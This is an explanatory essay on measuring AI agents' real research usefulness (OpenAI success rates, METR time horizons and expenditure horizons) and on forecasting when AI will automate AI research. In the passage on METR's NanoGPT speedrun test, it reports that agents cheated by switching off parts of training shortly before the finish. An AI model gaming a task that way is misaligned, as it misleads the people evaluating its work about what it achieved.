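Programming has the lowest rate, though it is the field in which models do best on benchmarks. So whether a computer can check the work doesn't explain all the differences in rates. Code for serving models has to fit into a large existing system and run efficiently, and a mistake may appear only under heavy use. Length may also explain some of the differences, if the coding jobs researchers ask for tend to be longer.

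OpenAI explained in September that it used an AI classifier, rather than people, to judge whether the agent had succeeded in each session and to estimate how long a person would have taken. The analysis left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. That could make the agents look more capable than they are, because TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

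OpenAI warns that some of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). In principle, these changes could explain the whole rise. For example, if agents always succeeded at 80% of easy jobs and 20% of hard ones, an increase in the share of easy jobs from 5% to 43% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

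There are signs of a shift in this direction. Between January and August, OpenAI saw notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks. People tend to give a tool harder jobs as they come to trust it, which would hide some of the improvement. The net effect could go either way. Agents probably improved at least somewhat, given how much benchmark scores rose over the same months.

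A success rate of 46% can be very useful or worse than nothing, depending on how long it takes to check the work. If a task takes a person $T$ hours, the agent succeeds with probability $q$, and checking takes $v$ hours, then delegating it saves on average

$$qT - v$$

hours, provided that the person catches every failure and then does the job from scratch. For a three-hour task with $q=0.46$ and half an hour of checking, the saving is about 53 minutes. If checking takes an hour and a half, the person loses 7 minutes. An error that gets past the check can cost far more than either.

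Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The speedup is harder to measure. The article also reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

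### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that such data contradict the famous charts. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. (Google published a similar chart, for a single period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model.) From the models' capability-index scores, one would predict 80% horizons of roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

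On METR's logistic curve, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes is compatible with a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks. If we represent each of OpenAI's two time ranges by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the curve through the two success rates gives these horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

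The exact match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he adjusted OpenAI's success rates and this curve is fitted to only two points. Calculating an 80% horizon this way also requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones used to fit it.

Naam adjusted upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. If 10% of the requests had been impossible for anyone, the 16 minutes calculated above would become 26, and if 20% had been, it would become 44. Even the larger correction leaves a factor of 12 between the data and the prediction. It's also unclear that ambiguous requests should be excluded, since an experienced colleague would often work out what the researcher meant.

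The timings could account for much more. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could then take one of METR's contractors 160, which would cut the gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. The size of the correction depends on whose working time the classifier estimated. If it estimated an average programmer's time, no correction is needed. The classifier's estimates could also be consistently too high or too low.

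The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain, because nobody measured the nine-hour figure. The longest 80% horizon on Naam's version of METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure, not 33 times, though later models should have longer horizons, so the true ratio is probably higher than 15. At a 50% success rate, GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week is about 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated above, and a tenfold difference in speed would explain most of that gap.

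People don't always meet an 80% standard either. Epoch AI notes that METR's contractors succeeded on only about half of the tasks that took an hour. Many failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to a model, such as boredom or a payment scheme that made giving up early worthwhile, so an OpenAI researcher would presumably do better. A fair comparison would still need researchers' success rate on the same requests, and there is no such figure.

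Naam's ratio of 33 is therefore uncertain, because a reasonable choice of whose time to count can shrink it to 3. His more important claim is that the gap is growing, and a constant error in the timings wouldn't affect that. By the rough curves above, OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, while its 80% horizon barely moved. At the rate The Information reported for benchmark tasks, doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would have grown almost fourfold.

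### The price of a small improvement

Success rates are also of little use for tasks that a person can do more or less well. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure METR has proposed for these tasks, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice for smaller budgets and people for larger ones. The budget covers wages, the cost of running the agent, and the computing power for experiments.

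METR estimated how much work went into the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, each 1% speedup would cost roughly $2,500.

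If an agent that has spent $x$ dollars has achieved a speedup of $g(x)$ per cent, its expenditure horizon is the $x$ for which

$$g(x) = \frac{x}{2500}.$$

For example, suppose an agent finds a 1% speedup for $1,000 and then finds no further improvements. If people would have to spend $2,500 to find a 1% speedup, the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500.

METR started the agents from the March 2026 record and let them spend up to $10,000 per run. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but most just adjusted settings. The agents cheated several times, for instance by switching off parts of the training shortly before the finish.

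At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, a substantial amount for an agent to match. But METR puts the total human effort in the contest at about $250,000. These figures are rough. A 33-fold speedup equals about 350 successive gains of 1%. At $2,500 each, those gains would have cost almost $900,000, so either the early ones were much cheaper or one of the estimates is wrong.

The score in this contest is a measured time, so a lack of exact feedback can't explain the agents' weakness. They made easy improvements and then had too few good ideas to keep going, much like the agents that wrote the rejected papers. However, the models METR tested are now old, and don't include Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or anything later. METR also tested agents working alone, while most researchers use them as assistants. A person who knew when to use the agent could in theory do better than a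 person or an agent working alone, although METR has sometimes found that people with AI did worse than people without it.

### Which gaps will last

Specialists are faster than contractors by a roughly constant factor. If that factor is ten, models need 3.3 extra doublings to reach the same number of hours of specialists' work. At 3.6 months per doubling, this delays the result by a year and changes nothing else. Even a factor of 33 would delay it by only about 18 months, as long as horizons for real work grow as fast as those on benchmarks.

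If maintainers instead kept rejecting half of all test-passing fixes, whatever their length, even a model with a perfect test score would get only 50% of its fixes accepted. But progress can probably close this gap, because a project's conventions are visible in its existing code, and developers can train models on maintainers' past decisions.

How much context a model lacks depends on the employer as much as on the model. A better model can ask better questions and search more documents, but it can't read a conversation that nobody recorded. Some companies will quickly give agents more access, while others have good privacy or security reasons not to.

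The gap in judgment is the most likely to widen. Developers can keep using reinforcement learning to improve the skills that benchmarks measure, but models' ability to choose research directions, which no program can grade, may improve more slowly. OpenAI's researchers say that agents still lack "research taste", though one of them had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. The researchers who led pretraining said that people had come up with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, but that they had developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, with an agent.

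Even if judgment improves steadily, it will matter more as agents take over the rest of the work. Suppose agents cut the time needed for four fifths of a researcher's work to zero. The researcher then works five times as fast and spends all day on the fifth that agents can't do, so further progress on the other tasks doesn't speed up the research any more. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, so it expects research to speed up less than its figures on agent use suggest.

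OpenAI's slower growth since March could be an early sign of such a widening gap, or it could just mean that researchers now delegate harder jobs. To find out, OpenAI could give each new model the same few hundred old requests, with the files as they were at the time, and have the researchers who made the requests judge the results.

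## Forecasting when a capability will arrive

To forecast when AI will be able to do a researcher's job, a forecaster needs to know how current models score on some scale, how fast scores are rising, and what score a model would need for the job. Tests give the current score and the rate, though often with large errors. Forecasters usually have to guess the required score, and that guess can affect the forecast as much as any measurement.

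### Extending a trend

The simplest method assumes that the current rate continues. If time horizons double every $D$ months, they grow from $h_0$ to $h_1$ in

$$t = D\log_2\frac{h_1}{h_0}$$

months. Going from 16 hours, the most that METR's older tasks could measure reliably, to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. That is about 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or 24 months at seven.

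If the starting value is ten times too high, models need another 3.3 doublings, which adds 12 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. This delay is the same however distant the target is, but an error in the doubling time matters more for distant targets. For a horizon of a working year (2,000 hours), the forecast is 25 months at the faster rate and 49 at the slower one.

In a note for METR, one of the main researchers behind the original time-horizon study stood by its extrapolation that models would reach a time horizon of one working month in 2030. That date looks too late. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, a working month is only 2.1 doublings away, and models would reach it before the end of 2027 even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

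Others expected the recent fast growth to end soon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their compute, it can't keep growing faster than their total compute. The post's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the doubling time reported in November 2026 was still about 3.6 months.

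According to the post, companies also can't keep multiplying their spending on chips much beyond 2030, because the next steps would cost trillions of dollars. If they haven't built human-level AI by then, progress could slow for many years. A forecaster can therefore reasonably think that human-level AI is most likely to arrive in the next few years and still give a good deal of probability to dates decades away.

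A correct date for a horizon may still be a poor guide to what models with that horizon can do. The post guessed that a horizon of about six months would let AI companies do research twice as fast. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, mostly because of AI, when the best reported horizon was about a working week. (Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer horizons.)

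Horizons of months or years are also hard to define. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can complete a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do the whole job alone. A METR author thinks there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involves interacting with a person.

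### When a judge can't tell the difference

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, uses pretraining loss instead of task length. It estimates how much compute a developer would need to train a model whose writing a judge could not distinguish from a human expert's. Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the standard because cheap automated research would probably transform the economy.

Suppose that an ideal judge reads a text one token at a time and knows how probable each token is if a human is writing, $p$, and if the model is writing, $q$. Each token multiplies the odds in favour of a human author by $p/q$. If a human did write the text, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

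$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\ln\frac{p}{q}\right] = \mathbb{E}_p[-\ln q]-\mathbb{E}_p[-\ln p] = L-E$$

per token, where $L$ is the model's loss and $E$ is the floor that no model can beat. This difference is the excess loss that scaling laws predict. Starting from even odds, the judge needs about

$$k=\frac{\ln 100}{L-E}$$

tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1. With an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token (nats are the units of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms), that is $4.605/0.01$, or about 460 tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla had an excess loss of about 0.16 by the corrected formula, so the judge would recognise its writing after about 30.

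Human judges need more text than an ideal judge. Epoch polled its own staff, whose median guess was 53 times as many tokens. With an excess loss of 0.01, a person would then need about 24,000 tokens, roughly the length of four average scientific papers. Epoch's central requirement was similar, at about 21,000 tokens.

The corrected version of Hoffmann's formula gives an excess loss of 0.01 at about $3\times10^{30}$ operations, thousands of times more than the largest training runs of late 2025 used. With Hoffmann's original constants, the figure is about 200 times higher. Besiroglu, who had helped devise the Direct Approach, found the mistake in Hoffmann's formula a year after Epoch used it.

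The guesses about the judge matter even more. With the corrected constants, halving the excess loss takes about 50 times the compute. At Epoch's 85th percentile, the judge's slowness is 290 instead of 53. A judge that slow would overlook five and a half times as much excess loss, and the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 14,000. Epoch called the slowness perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

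Epoch estimated a date by comparing the requirement with projections of spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms. It ran the calculation many times with different values for each. The median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch presented this as an illustration of current trends, not as its overall view.

There is some reason to infer ability from successful imitation. If no judge could tell a model's full-length papers from an expert's, the model's reasoning would have to be about as good as the expert's, since a judge could use bad arguments to identify the model. Imitation may be harder than the research, because a model that overused semicolons would fail the test even if its science was good. Epoch therefore treated its estimate as a soft upper bound and lowered it using a rule of thumb that reduces a requirement of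 $10^{32}$ operations to $10^{30}$.

But a paper only reports research, so a model could write a convincing account of an experiment that nobody did. Research also involves notes, failed attempts and conversations that rarely appear in published papers, and it can take far more than 21,000 tokens. By the corrected formula, a model would need over $10^{11}$ times the compute to pass as human over text a hundred times as long.

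The derivation also uses the model's predictions on human-written text. When a model writes a long text, it has to continue from its own mistakes, and its loss on human text doesn't measure how well it does that. The judge could therefore recognise the model's writing sooner than $k$ suggests.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, identified another assumption, that a human judge differs from an ideal one only in being slower. Real judges may miss some clues however much they read. Sempere expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether scaling laws would continue to hold. Even if they do, estimates of the floor $E$ are uncertain by a few hundredths, more than the entire excess loss of 0.01 that the method is meant to predict.

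### When AI speeds up its own development

Trend extrapolation and the Direct Approach both leave out the effect of AI on AI research. Better models can help build their successors sooner, which would shorten every later step. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, built a model with 33 parameters to represent this feedback. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI capable enough that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

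The original version dates this milestone from METR's time horizons. It therefore needs an assumption about whether each doubling will be easier or harder than the last. Suppose that the first doubling takes $D$ months and that each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

$$t=D\,(1+r+\dots+r^{\,n-1})=D\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

months, or simply $nD$ if $r=1$. For example, start from a horizon of 5 hours in November 2025, about that of Claude Opus 4.5, and let the first doubling take 5.5 months. If an Automated Coder needs ten doublings, to a horizon of about two and a half working years, the results are as follows.

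| $r$ | First three doublings | All ten doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 months | 3.0 years | Late 2028 |
| 1.0 | 17 months | 4.6 years | Mid-2030 |
| 1.1 | 18 months | 7.3 years | Early 2033 |
| 1.2 | 20 months | 11.9 years | Late 2037 |

After three doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are only five months apart, although their final dates are nine years apart. A twofold error in one horizon would hide the five-month difference. In the full model, which also includes compute growth and feedback from automation, METR's author reports that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

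There is a good argument that $r$ must eventually be below 1. A model that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. But this doesn't show when the doublings will start to get shorter, or whether that will happen before AI can automate coding.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) responds to this sensitivity with an 8-parameter model. A simpler model is easier to understand and less likely to fit noise in the data, though it may leave out something important.

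The AI Futures Project came to share some of these doubts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August that basing dates on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They estimate the doubling time of uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. For example, an increase in uplift from 1.5 to 2 counts as a doubling, because uplift minus 1 rises from 0.5 to 1. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but the method depends on measuring it accurately, and much of the evidence comes from programmers' estimates of their own speed.

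### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's finding at Anthropic surprised the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters.

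A speed-up of 1.7 times would bring dates forward a good deal even if it grew no further. A milestone that requires four years of progress at the old rate would take 2.4 years at a steady 1.7 times that rate. If the pace started at 1.7 times the old rate and doubled every year, the milestone would take 1.4 years.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when AI would reach the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

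| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating uplift per point of Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of R&D that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent because they rely heavily on recent data from Anthropic. A mistake in those data could move most of the dates in the same direction. The self-reports are especially uncertain. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees reported a 12-fold speed-up in October, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Fitting an exponential curve to such answers assumes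 that employees' output doubles when their perceived speed-up doubles.

The February date has a different weakness. To get it, the team discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, which was nearly all of them. This is the right procedure if the model is sound and an unlikely outcome occurred. But such a large mismatch is also evidence that the model is wrong, in which case the few simulated futures that match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

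All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. In August, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them about the pace of progress, had given it a 50% chance before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to such a system by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat the fastest scenario as the expected one. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year. Infobae reports, however, that METR has little confidence in this finding because it changed its mind several times during the investigation. METR also warns that progress from 2023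 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it is.

### Panels and prediction platforms

Large groups of forecasters give much later dates than the AI Futures Project. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) in April and May 2026. According to its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

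In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" system.

Some of the difference comes from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The weaker Metaculus question requires one system to pass a short list of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. But the stronger Metaculus question, unlike the panel's definition, also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, and its date is still 15 years earlier than the superforecasters'. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so people who expect rapid progress may be overrepresented. The panel is more balanced, but its members may follow AI less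 closely.

Asking forecasters what would change their minds can be more informative than asking for a date. METR (2025) reported forecasts of whether AI progress would accelerate threefold. If tests showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, experts gave this a median chance of 20.5% and superforecasters 18%. Seeing AI beat people on the day-long research tasks in RE-Bench would hardly have changed their forecasts, because many already expected it to do so by 2027.

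The twofold acceleration at Anthropic came before anyone had shown that AI could do such month-long projects better than people. This suggests that the panel overestimated how capable AI must be to speed up research. The comparison is loose, though, because METR measured benchmark progress at one company and the panel was considering a larger acceleration.

### How past forecasts have done

The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published it, and that their medians were somewhat later. These are consistent, because a forecaster can think 2027 is more likely than any other year and still give only a 25% chance to AI arriving by then.

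*Checking in on AI-2027* found that by the end of September 2025 almost all of the scenario's predictions for August had come true, so progress was about a month behind. It acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to check. When Kokotajlo's team graded the 2025 predictions itself, it put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, based mostly on measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Research had sped up by only 17% as much as the scenario predicted. By November 2026, the team estimated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

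The authors' forecasts moved almost as much. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) delayed their median dates for fully automated coding by three to five years, mainly because they had changed how they modelled AI research. The same group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had been more conservative from the start, notes that the authors moved towards its position during 2025 before two of them moved back.

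People should revise forecasts when evidence arrives, but the 2025 revision came mostly from rebuilding the model. If better equations can move a median by several years without much new evidence, the true uncertainty is wider than the spread any one version of the model gives.

Forecasters who expected slower progress have made larger mistakes on some questions. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

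Specialists who follow the companies closely have also been too cautious. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

A forecast can also go wrong because of a single input. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra made a forecast much like Epoch's later one, based on the compute needed to train a transformative model. She predicted spending and chip prices quite well, but assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by about 30% a year. The real figure was closer to 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243, so the forecast underestimated efficiency by a factor of about 65.

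### Forecasts that agree on the benchmarks

Since many sceptics underestimated benchmark scores, it is tempting to trust whoever predicted them correctly about general ability too. But a correct prediction supports one theory over another only if the other theory made it less likely. If $A$ and $B$ are two theories of AI progress, the evidence changes the odds between them by

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{scores})}{P(B\mid\text{scores})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{scores}\mid A)}{P(\text{scores}\mid B)}.$$

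Suppose Ada expects models to get better at choosing research directions as fast as they get better at programming. Ben expects the same progress in programming but thinks research judgment will lag by twenty years. If both gave an 80% chance to the benchmark scores that models have reached, the ratio of their probabilities is 1, and those scores give no reason to prefer Ada's theory to Ben's. Clara gave the same scores a 5% chance, so the odds of her theory against each of theirs fall by a factor of 16.

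A long list of correct benchmark predictions can also be weaker evidence than it looks. One improvement in training may raise scores on twenty benchmarks at once, so a forecaster who expected that improvement gets all twenty predictions right for the same reason.

To choose between Ada and Ben, someone would have to look at results on which they disagree, such as how useful researchers find an agent's ideas for experiments. Benchmark scores can be a poor guide to such results. AI 2027's predictions for 2025 were much closer on benchmarks than on the speed-up of research, and anyone who assumed that both were equally accurate would have expected far more automation than there was.

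The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI may automate all white-collar work before 2028, and we will know within about thirteen months whether it does. Because the forecasters' probabilities range from 35% to 65%, either outcome will be only weak evidence about their methods. Their more detailed predictions, such as how much AI is speeding up research at several dates during 2027, would be a better test.
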